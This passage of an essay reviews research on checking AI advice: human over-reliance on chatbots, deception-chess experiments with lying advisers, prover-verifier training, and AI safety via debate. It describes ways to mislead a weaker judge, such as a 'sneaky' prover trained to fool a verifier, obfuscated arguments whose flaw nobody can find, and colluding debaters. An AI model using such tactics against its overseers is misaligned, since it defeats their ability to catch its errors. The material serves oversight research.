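Yet people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more likely to be right. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which online sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answers they used the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot might say the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a whole genus. Someone who looked this up could easily find pages about mosquitoes that seemed to confirm the mistake. Searching does little to catch a chatbot's errors if it tends to return the same answer whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

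Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy, but mainly when the chatbot had been right. When the chatbot was wrong, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers gave their own estimate, saw an answer from the language model GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. The freelancers knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right 75% of the time.

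That is about 16 hours of research per person. The freelancers who had only the model's answer got 74% of the questions right, so they would have done no worse by copying every answer. Research also made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Many said this was because they had found nothing that contradicted the model. One, researching a medical question, concluded from this that the model had to be right.

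Finding no mistake is weak evidence that an answer is right if the search would probably have missed one. Suppose that an amateur's research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, research that finds nothing should raise a person's confidence only to 79%. Across all the wrong answers, average confidence should fall to about 63%, because the person discovers one mistake in five. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so people must have seen more support in what they read than was there. The research still had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

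People fail in different ways in these experiments, so they need different help. Shaw and Nave's participants often had a check that worked but didn't use it, and money and feedback partly corrected this. The freelancers worked hard at a check that rarely exposed mistakes in surgery or law. Paying them more to try harder would probably have achieved little, because they needed better evidence or someone who knew the subject.

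### Saying "I don't know"

Someone who has no good way to check an AI's advice can still decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects whether people do so. They asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. People could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know.

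In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI, but only 3% of the time when they could ask it. The same thing happened when the AI's answer appeared on screen without their asking. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must therefore have led some people to abandon correct answers, as well as giving wrong ones to people who had none. Where confidence was measured, it rose from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 100.

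Financial incentives helped only a little. In another experiment, people won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder on every question. They could expect to make money by answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. People declined to answer 41% of the time without AI and 8% of the time with it. On these figures, they lost about 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it.

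The experiments didn't record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere, so they don't show how many people tried to check. The advice was also almost always wrong, which people couldn't have known in advance. If the AI had usually been right, following it would have been sensible. Their high confidence about a detail is harder to defend, because the AI's advice was their only evidence for it.

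### Answering before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Fok and Weld note that advice shown too early can anchor people's judgement, so they start from the AI's answer and don't move far enough from it. Answering first prevents this and shows people where they disagree with the AI.

Knowing whether a person and an AI agree can be valuable. Suppose the person is right on 70% of two-choice questions and the AI on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 60% of the questions, and their shared answer will be right 87.5% of the time. When they disagree, the AI will be right only 56% of the time, so the person should spend most of their checking time on those questions. But if the person is only guessing, the AI's answer is right 75% of the time whether they agree or not. Agreement is also weaker evidence if people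 and the AI tend to fall for the same tempting wrong answers.

Answering first takes time and effort, and people tend to like it less. They can also still be misled. The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had answered every question before they talked to the AI, and the freelancers had given their own estimates before they saw the model's answers.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI can also look for mistakes in another AI's answer, or in its own. A critique is most useful when the person can confirm the flaw, for example by running a program on an empty list to see whether it crashes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than human reviewers, but it reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer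 imaginary ones.

When a critic raises a false alarm, a person who can test it loses time, and a person who can't may reject a correct answer. A critic may also miss mistakes it would have made itself.

Recchia and colleagues tried a milder form of this help. For each answer, half of their freelancers received six questions to research, written by the model that had given the answer. This group got 73% right, compared with 74% for the freelancers without this guidance. For the 12 questions that the model had got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% for those the model had marked as high priority. Many would also have taken a long time to research. Some freelancers worked through the list, found that everything agreed with the model and concluded that it was right.

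Showing people arguments for both possible answers had mixed results. In a shorter experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it got 69% right, and those who first read arguments for both answers got 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the research, adds that the arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong. Overall, the arguments gave no clear advantage, much as Si's team had found with explanations of both sides.

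### Training a model to be easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can follow, as Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They started from the finding that training a model only to get right answers can make its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

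Kirchner's team trained a small model, the *verifier*, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They also trained a larger model to write solutions that the verifier would accept, rewarding it for correct ones in a helpful role and wrong ones in a sneaky role. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions from both roles and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to fool, so the helpful solutions had to become clearer to be accepted.

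The clearer solutions also helped people, although no people took part in the training. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The same procedure therefore produces both a model that explains well and a model that is good at misleading people, so developers have to be sure which one they are using.

The helpful model also solved fewer problems than one trained only to get right answers, a loss that Kirchner's team called a "legibility tax". Developers might avoid some of it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite the solution for the reader. A harder limitation is that the training needed problems with known answers to determine which solutions to reward. Such answers are available for school mathematics, but not for a chess engine's quiet move or a business plan.

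It is also unclear how much any of these methods helps when the adviser is strong and usually right. As of early 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which such a method helped human judges more than letting a leading model choose an answer and argue for it.

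## Chess games with lying advisers

Das and Chernova's chess players received only good advice. In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested a harder test, in which a weak player gets advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly want the weak player to lose. If the weak player still does better than without advice, people may be able to use advice from AI systems they can't trust.

A LessWrong user called Zane took up the suggestion, named the game "deception chess" and reported the first result within three weeks (*Deception Chess*, 2023). The experiment needed four people, a modest chess program as the opponent and a few free hours, whereas the one Miller and colleagues had proposed in 2020 needed four specially trained AI systems.

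The design requires a program that nearly always beats the player and advisers who nearly always beat the program, so that a win suggests the player got good moves from the advisers. The advisers could explain their recommendations and argue with each other. Zane didn't let them use engines, because they were supposed to explain their own reasoning, or lie about it, and they couldn't have explained an engine's.

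One volunteer suggested that when one adviser calls a move great and another calls it a blunder, the two could play the game out from there while the player watches who wins. Zane ruled this out because people who take advice from AI usually can't test a plan without carrying it out for real. Another volunteer doubted that the ban could work, since advisers are already playing the game out in words when one says that a knight capture refutes the move and the other answers that the queen then wins.

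### A win for the player

In the first game, Alex played Komodo 12 with advice from Zane, who was honest, and from Aphyer and Adam Yedidia, who were liars. Someone else had assigned the roles at random. Zane put Alex's strength at very roughly 800 to 900, while all three advisers were at about 1500 to 1600. Komodo 12 had an official rating of 1600, but Zane guessed that it really played at 1200 to 1300. The four talked in an online chat for two and a half hours, and Alex sent a screenshot after each move.

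Alex won, but he put a 70% probability on Aphyer, one of the liars, being the honest adviser. If he had picked one adviser and followed that person throughout, he would probably have picked the wrong one.

According to his comments in *Deception Chess*, he managed without knowing whom to trust by concentrating on the moves instead of testing the advisers. He asked whether each recommended move would leave him better off than the other advisers' suggestions. He recognised many of the moves as good, although he wouldn't have thought of them himself. He also avoided positions that looked risky, even when the advisers strongly recommended them.

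Alex took it as a strong sign when all three advisers agreed. This makes sense because one of them was honest, but an honest adviser can still be wrong. On move 17, Adam suggested pushing a pawn to d6, and the others hardly objected. The push was White's first serious mistake. Zane had considered two replies and missed a third, in which a Black pawn attacked White's bishop.

Agreement between two advisers is harder to interpret. LordWilmgaddark looked for more volunteers in *Deception chess*, a post on Chess.com. Someone replied that because two of the three advisers are liars, any move two advisers recommend should be wrong, so the player could choose the third adviser's move. LordWilmgaddark answered that liars don't have to give bad advice every time.

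### A lie that turned out to be true

On move 21 the advisers disagreed about whether White's queen should go to d3 or d5. Zane and Adam wanted d5. Aphyer privately agreed but wanted Alex to play a weaker move, so pretended to worry that the queen could get trapped on d5. Aphyer also suggested that d5 was probably a plot by Zane. Alex believed this and moved the queen to d3.

An engine later confirmed the worry. On d5, the queen would have had White's pawns diagonally behind it and Black's pawns on either side, so it could have retreated only straight back down its column. Black could have blocked that column by moving a bishop to d4 with check. The honest adviser had recommended what might have been a losing blunder, and a lying adviser had accidentally talked Alex out of it.

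Alex's caution served him well here. On move 30 it led him to reject a move that Zane believed would win. Zane wanted to push a pawn to f7 and let Black take it, because the resulting exchanges would leave a simple ending in White's favour. Everyone was suspicious of a move that gave something away, so Alex moved his queen instead. This did no harm, because his position was good enough to win anyway, and he pushed the same pawn a move later.

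Aphyer planned to earn Alex's trust by being almost entirely honest and betray him later, like the hostile oracle in Miller and colleagues' game of doors. Alex came to trust Aphyer, but Komodo gave away material in the opening and made several simple mistakes after move 25, so the game was over before Aphyer had done any real damage. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough.

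There is also some evidence that Alex didn't judge every move on its merits. Aphyer recalled that Zane and Adam once recommended the same move. Aphyer called it fine but mentioned another, and Alex played that one without asking Zane or Adam about it.

### A loss for a newcomer

The second game had a larger skill gap between player and advisers. Max was new to chess and unsure how to read its notation. His three advisers were each rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and his opponent, Komodo 10, had an official rating of 1400 there. Conor was honest, while Blake and Henri were lying.

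Max was playing Black. By move 22 his queen stood on g2, next to White's queen on f2. His knight had been protecting his queen, but it had just left to capture a pawn with check, and White's king had moved out of check. Blake suggested using the knight to take a rook in the corner. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder. The group was short of time, so Max took the rook immediately. White's queen then captured his undefended queen, and White checkmated him on move 34.

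A beginner could have checked this advice quickly by looking at which pieces White could capture next, which would have shown that Max's queen was at risk. Max could have exchanged queens first and taken the rook a move later. Like many of Shaw and Nave's participants, he probably could have checked the advice but didn't. Zane blamed the lack of time, since Max often hurried for fear of running out later. The game used a little over two of the three hours available.

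Max judged the advisers better than Alex had. After the game he said he was sure Blake was lying, though he may have become sure only after losing his queen, which was good evidence of it. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he named Henri with 90% confidence. Even so, identifying liars is of limited use to a player who also needs to find a good move. Max lost, whereas Alex had won despite misjudging his advisers.

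### When the argument turns to general principles

Most of the advice in Max's game was harder to check than the rook capture. The advisers could hardly discuss any line longer than one or two moves with him, so they argued from general strategic ideas. Zane noticed that this made it harder for Conor to justify his suggestions over the liars'.

A lying adviser is much safer citing a general principle than recommending a specific line of moves, which one good reply can refute. On move 17, for example, Conor strongly suggested exchanging queens, while Blake and Henri wanted a knight move. Chess teachers recommend exchanging pieces in some positions and keeping them for an attack in others, so either side can cite a respectable rule. A newcomer can't judge the details of the position that determine which rule applies. One commenter concluded that once the gap in ability is too large, the weaker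 person can follow only general principles, which aren't enough in a complicated situation.

Chris Land, a FIDE Master, commented that people often play a weak move because they never see the strong one, rather than because they consider and reject it. When he goes over games with students, he sometimes offers three moves and asks which is best. They choose one and explain why, without noticing that a fourth move is checkmate. Land suggested that a lying adviser could exploit this by recommending a weak move and comparing it only with weaker ones.

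### Do confusion and haste belong in the test?

Zane thought that the short time limit and Max's trouble with notation made the second game a worse model of people taking advice from AI. On move 15, for instance, the advisers suggested moving a pawn to h6, but Max moved a different pawn to g6.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that people who take advice from a much more capable AI will also be confused and short of time. The commenter said that preventing simple mistakes is part of an adviser's job, and that a team of honest advisers would have stopped to teach Max the notation. If an honest adviser can't do that because the player suspects a trick, that is an important finding. Conor did explain some notation during the opening.

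Another commenter thought that players need some basic competence, because someone who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with honest advisers, and the loss would give little evidence about the effect of lying. The commenter compared this to testing deception by giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who has never written code. The first commenter replied that people may understand the safety of very capable AI about as well as that grandmother understands programming. Zane then conceded that the design had included the time limit but not the confusion about the rules.

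The two sides were asking different questions. One was whether a confused newcomer can use such advice at all, in which case the newcomer's mistakes are part of what the experiment should test. The other was how much damage the lying advisers do, which can't be measured without knowing how the same newcomer would do with three honest advisers. Zane's games didn't include that comparison, so it is unknown how much of Max's loss was due to lies.

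### Willis's written debates

While Zane looked for more players, another LessWrong user, Richard Willis, wrote a version that anyone could try alone. His *AI debate* (2023) presents two chess positions. In each, two "AIs", both written by Willis, recommend different moves, and one of them is lying. He intended the puzzles for players below about 1700 on Chess.com and asked them not to use an engine.

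In the first position, adviser A, the honest one, recommended moving Black's queen to c5, which was the stronger move. Adviser B recommended exchanging queens at once. The whole argument was fixed in advance. A player rated 2100 studied it for a few minutes, chose the exchange and called A's objection to it total nonsense. That objection was Willis's own opinion.

A reader rated about 1450 spent more than 20 minutes on the same debate. This reader sided with A at first, then noticed that A's long line left out a promising bishop move. The reader couldn't follow the rest of the line and began to suspect a trick. By then they were too tired to examine B's argument as carefully, so they chose B. An engine later showed that the bishop move was best. A, the honest adviser, had missed it and lost the reader's trust as a result.

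Another reader correctly guessed the queen move, mostly by reasoning that the exchange looked like the move a human would choose, so Willis had probably used an engine to find something better. The reader was only about 60% confident in this theory and admitted that it would spoil the experiment, because it relied on how people make puzzles rather than on the position.

Willis conceded that the two moves were too close in value. He had also left out many replies to keep the text short, including one that the 2100 player thought important. The exchange left Black better off than White, so readers who chose it picked the weaker of two reasonable moves. Their choices are weak evidence of whether they would have noticed advice that loses a game.

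### The question nobody asked

The second position was a much better test. White had a pawn on g4 that a Black pawn could capture. Adviser C recommended h3, which protects the g4 pawn. Adviser D recommended h4, which leaves the g4 pawn unprotected but prepares an attack. Readers could question both advisers, who answered only those questions and didn't respond to each other.

D claimed that Black couldn't afford to capture the pawn, because White then had this combination:

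1. White's bishop gives check on h7, and Black's king moves to the corner.
2. White's knight gives check on g6, and the king takes the bishop.
3. The knight takes a rook on f8 with another check, and the king steps back.
4. The knight takes a bishop on e6.

D's line ended there, but Black's queen can then take the knight. Players usually count a knight or bishop as three pawns and a rook as five. White has lost a pawn, a bishop and a knight, worth seven, and Black has lost a rook and a bishop, worth eight. So White does come out slightly ahead in material, as D said, but D lied in claiming that this makes the position good for White.

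One reader questioned both advisers. The reader asked D what would happen if Black answered h4 by moving a knight to e4 or by taking the h-pawn with the queen, and asked C about a possible later position. The reader also tried a bluff, claiming to trust neither adviser and to be choosing between two moves of their own. Willis recognized the bluff, and since he was writing both advisers' parts, both C and D knew about it.

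The reader then chose h4, with 75% confidence that D was honest. Willis revealed the engine's scores:

| White's move | Who recommended it | Engine score, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| h3 | C, the honest adviser | +2 |
| g5 or Kh1 | The reader, as a bluff | 0 |
| h4 | D, the liar | −2 |

Either of the moves in the bluff would have been better than the one the reader trusted.

The reader had never asked C about the simplest reply to h4, capturing the pawn on g4. They had accepted D's claim that Black couldn't do this, and looked for traps in the other lines. They should have asked C, "If I play h4 and Black takes on g4, who is better after D's combination?" C had already given most of the answer. When the reader asked about Kh1, a different first move, C showed the same combination and said it won material but left Black slightly better, because Black's knight was strong and White's rooks had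 little to do.

The reader also asked D, but not C, how Black could hold the position after h3. D's plan relied on moving a knight to e4. According to Willis, White can exchange that knight, and every ending that follows is winning because Black's remaining bishop is so bad. C could have explained this if the reader had asked.

These questions would have revealed where the advisers disagreed but, as Willis himself acknowledged, perhaps not whom to believe. The reader later studied the line with an engine and still couldn't see why Black was winning after six moves by each side. They decided that the questions they had asked never justified 75% confidence.

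Willis had a similar difficulty when writing. He thought arguments about specific lines would never settle anything, because there are too many possible continuations. But he couldn't rely on general principles either, since both advisers could use them equally well and the right move depends on specific lines.

### The cost of suspicion

Suspicion also gets in the way of good advice. After the first game, Zane wondered whether an honest adviser should avoid recommending moves that look suspicious, such as the pawn push to f7, but thought it risky to help someone by being less than honest. A commenter suggested saying openly, "I think this move is best, but I know it looks suspicious, so I recommend this safer one." The player would get a slightly weaker move but wouldn't have to trust the adviser as much.

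People can also be suspicious of the wrong things. On move 7 of the first game, Adam recommended a bishop move and afterwards feared that it had given him away, although an engine rated it about as highly as the move Alex played. Later he suggested a king move that everyone disliked, and felt he had to keep defending it because an honest adviser wouldn't change their mind just because two liars objected. An honest adviser might therefore look equally stubborn.

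Chess players often ignore good advice even when no adviser is lying. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* describes an experiment in which tournament players judged positions and could revise their answers after seeing an adviser's. High-quality advice raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 percentage points, to 50.8% among stronger players and 42.5% among weaker ones. If they had followed the advice whenever it was likely to help, the stronger players would have gained 22 points and the weaker ones 30. The weaker players, who needed the advice more, got only about a third of its possible benefit.

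Warning a team about a possible liar can help when there is one and hurt when there isn't. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), teams of language models played chess. When no liar was present, a warning lowered their median final score from +198 to +46.5 centipawns. Against the most damaging liars, a warning raised the median from −284.5 to +145.

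### How strong the evidence is

Zane called Alex's win a hopeful sign, and it is some evidence that advice from a group with a dishonest majority can help. If Zane's estimates of strength are right, Alex alone would have scored about 9% against Komodo, and the advisers about 85%. A win would then be roughly nine times as likely if the advice let Alex play as well as his advisers as if it didn't help him at all. But the estimates were guesses, and Komodo's mistakes late in the game make it a real possibility that it played 200 rating points worse than Zane estimated. In that case, Alex would have scored 24% alone, and the ratio falls to about four.

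Max's loss is even harder to interpret. The player was weaker than in the first game, the advisers were stronger, and confusion about notation played a part. The result fits the idea that liars gain an advantage as the gap in skill grows, but any of these differences could explain it. As a newcomer, Max would probably have lost to the program without advice too, so his loss doesn't show that the advice made him play worse.

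The liars were also amateurs at chess and deception. Aphyer misread the most important position of the first game and didn't think we can infer much about a superhuman AI from the result. Alex doubted that his success would carry over to a larger gap in ability. In Willis's debates, only a few readers answered, one person played both advisers, and the second board was missing a White knight until a reader pointed it out.

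How often a liar has to lie also matters. One commenter on the original proposal compared two simple models of chess. In the first, a game is about 30 equally important decisions. Differences in skill add up over a whole game, but they are about √30, or five and a half, times harder to notice on a single move. Chess ratings run from about 800 to 3500, which is nine steps of 300 points, and one step is enough to tell two players apart reasonably well over their games. Judging by one move, there would be fewer than two such steps, so a player could hardly tell a strong adviser from a weak one. In the second model, most moves matter little and a few decide the game, so a liar can give good advice almost every time and wait for one of those few. Max's game looks more like the second model, since taking the rook turned a playable position into a lost one.

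Zane planned a follow-up that would have fixed some of these problems. *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, a request for material, describes separate positions for which advisers would recommend moves anonymously. Each position was to have one clearly best move, unlike Willis's first puzzle. Advisers rated about 2000 should nearly always find that move, and the player should have no chance of finding it alone. Zane wanted few positions with a forced win, because players can often verify those too easily.

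The follow-up doesn't seem to have taken place. Few people signed up, especially as advisers, and LordWilmgaddark later announced that the organiser had cancelled the experiment. Zane confirmed that it never got beyond two games. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with human players since.

A useful repeat wouldn't have to be very large. If a player would win one game in ten alone and half their games with the mixed advice, they would have about an 83% chance of winning at least four of ten games with advice. That chance would be about 1% if the advice made no difference. Another commenter suggested also using an opponent that the player normally beats, because losses would then show that the liars had done harm. The main obstacle is finding enough volunteers, since ten three-hour games, each with a player and three advisers, would take 120 hours of their time to test one player.

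## Two AI systems arguing before a non-expert

Zane's advisers could argue about anything, and the player still had to judge the position. In *debate*, a stricter procedure, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), mainly as a way to train AI. Each system gets a reward only for winning, so it should learn to find the other's mistakes and to avoid any that the other could expose. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as a question for experiments.

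### One path through the tree

In the main example in "AI Safety via Debate", someone asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. A debater who switches partway through to another answer, such as Hawaii, loses. The judge therefore only has to decide whether the passport will arrive in time, rather than compare everything about Alaska and Bali.

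A small game shows why checking one ending can be enough. Suppose White claims a forced win in two moves. White moves, Black replies, and White moves again, with two options each time, so there are eight possible endings.

| White's first move | Black's reply | Results of White's two possible second moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | win, no win |
| A | 2 | no win, no win |
| B | 1 | no win, win |
| B | 2 | win, no win |

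The claim is true, because White can play B and then has a winning move after either reply. But only three of the eight endings are wins, so a judge who looked at a few endings at random would probably reject the claim. In a debate, Alice chooses White's moves, Bob chooses Black's, and the judge sees only the final position. If both play as well as possible, that position is a win exactly when the claim is true. With 30 choices at each turn, there would be 27,000 endings, and the judge would still look at only one.

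The ending is informative only if the debaters are good. If Alice carelessly starts with A, Bob gives reply 2 and the judge rejects a true claim. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two Go professionals play a single game. The winner is probably the better player, even though the amateur can't evaluate the moves.

A beginner could get some evidence about whether a chess engine's quiet move is good by watching two equally strong engines play on from it, though Zane's rules didn't allow this. Outside games, debaters make statements instead of moves, so the argument has to end in something the judge can confirm, such as a delivery time.

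### What a weak judge could settle in principle

To measure the power of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that always finishes in polynomial time. Working alone, the program can settle only the questions it can answer itself. If an AI supplies certificates, the program can settle the questions in NP. With an opponent, it can also settle claims like "mate in two", and further turns add further layers:

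there is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃ … such that the judge accepts

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question and both sides play optimally, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every such question has an equivalent in the alternating form above. Alice chooses the "there is" terms and Bob the "for every" terms. If the answer is yes, Alice always has a winning choice, and if it is no, Bob does.

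Counting prime numbers is one example. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, of which 95 are at most 500 and 73 are larger. Suppose Alice claims there are 169. She also has to state the count for the lower half, and if she gives the correct 95, she is claiming 74 for the upper half. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. After about ten splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a trillion numbers, about 40 splits would be enough.

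"Optimal play" means that each debater always makes the best possible move, however much computing that takes. Bob must be able to count the primes himself to know which half contains the false count. The judge also has to get the last step right. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to handle all of PSPACE. The result probably doesn't cover chess on boards of every size, because that problem is EXPTIME-complete and complexity theorists expect EXPTIME to be larger than PSPACE.

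Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that this setup also assumes one of the two systems argues for the truth. If both are trying to get the judge to accept the same false answer, neither will challenge it. Their alternative needs only one system, which the judge restores to a saved state before each new question so that it can't remember the other questions and adjust its answers to fit them. The rewinding method works for computations whose result would stay the same if a small share of the underlying judgments changed. It fails if the system can store notes somewhere the judge doesn't erase.

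### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020, as Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, researchers held debates about physics questions with people as debaters and judges. They devised rules against several dishonest tactics. One tactic was to make a vague statement and later claim that it had meant something else. To counter this, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued, and quote any contradictions. But they found no rule that stopped *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal mistake that neither debater can locate.

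Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. It isn't, because it equals 83 × 97. A liar who says it is prime must claim that it has no factor from 2 to 89, since any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root. The liar splits this into two claims, that there is no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. The honest debater knows about 83 and points to the second range. After a few more splits, the judge divides 8,051 by 83 and catches the lie.

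Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find one. The honest debater therefore knows that one of the liar's two claims is false but not which one. If it guesses at each split, it has about a one in a million chance of still being in the right range after 20 splits.

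The judge can't simply side with a debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a liar can say the same about a long argument that is correct. With prime numbers, the judge might still be persuaded by the argument that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in the proof behind the test. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

They describe a general recipe for such arguments. The liar picks a related claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the answer look well supported. The liar doesn't need to know which assumptions are false, so even a perfect copy of the liar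 couldn't point them out.

A long honest argument can also fail because of one wrong step. The researchers' honest arguments about physics had around 30 steps when they were less than half complete. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, there is only a 74% chance that all of them are. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search for a mistake, or that still hold when a few steps are wrong. They think many important decisions aren't supported by either kind of argument.

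### Estimating instead of refuting

One solution is to write out the complete argument in advance. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that the debater with the correct answer can then expect to do better, even with limited computing power. But for a large change to a computer program, writing out the argument would mean documenting why every part works.

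Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short path and give the second debater an easier job:

1. Alice, the *prover*, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, states how likely the claims are to be true, separately and together.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
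4. She splits that claim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that the judge can decide.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate was, but only if she named the right direction. Bob loses whatever she earns. In the early rounds, Bob's new estimates test his old ones, and only the last round needs the judge's verdict.

Bob can beat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. Suppose the argument needs ten claims to be true, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that the argument fails. Alice can do no better than pick a claim at random. It is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she earns little.

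But a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates when all ten claims are true. Each estimate is again off by ten points, but his verdict on the whole argument is off by 100. The protocol therefore increases the rewards every round, so that an honest Alice can win back later what she loses at first. The necessary increase depends on the argument's *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each claim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. The chain of ten claims has a ρ of 10, since errors of ten points in each claim can change the probability of the conclusion by 100 points.

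An argument from many separate pieces of evidence tolerates error better than a chain of necessary claims. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and 80 of 120 do. At least 20 of those 80 must be mistaken to remove the majority. Even in the worst case, where mistakes always come in groups of exactly 20, each of the 80 studies must have a 25% chance of being wrong before the majority is certain to disappear. So ρ is 4, compared with 120 for a chain of 120 necessary claims.

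An honest prover can win if its argument is stable and it can correctly answer every smaller claim that might come up. Even when neither condition holds, an honest estimator can win on average against false answers, using computing power comparable to the prover's. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers that have only fragile arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake.

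The guarantee is weak. With a ρ of 4 and six rounds, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/4,096, although the last round alone can pay up to 1. With a ρ of 10, that falls to one in a million. The estimator needs more computing power to keep its errors smaller than these payoffs. The theorem also assumes that the judge decides the final claim correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three additional authors found and fixed the error.

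### Debates with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can usually ask questions. Julian Michael and colleagues tested both in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using questions about a text that the judges couldn't see. When humans did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. When AIs did, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to show a difference.

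The following year, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models did help weaker judges answer questions about such hidden texts, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters saw, the judge didn't consistently do better with debate than alone. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge hadn't read.

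People also seem to benefit from debates about facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and changed from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten less familiar subjects, such as quantum computers, mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that someone had or had not built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. In this example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into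 such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. Someone with the wrong general belief was likely to choose the false statement.

Some participants next read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Others questioned a single copy that defended either the true or the false statement. Everyone then chose again. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up. They kept 507 responses across five versions of the experiment, but the main comparison involves only 172 people.

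| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58 out of 100 | 57 out of 100 |
| Average confidence after | 68 out of 100 | 73 out of 100 |

The improvement after debates was statistically significant, but 57.6% accuracy is modest when there are only two answers. Someone guessing on 92 such questions would do at least that well about 9% of the time. A person who relied on these verdicts would still be wrong more than 40% of the time.

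The starting beliefs complicate the comparison. Carro and colleagues aimed for groups in which about half the people held the wrong general belief, so that they could count changes in both directions. But on the specific questions, the debate group's accuracy started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. If its 23 changes of mind had happened regardless of who was right, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points instead of 16.

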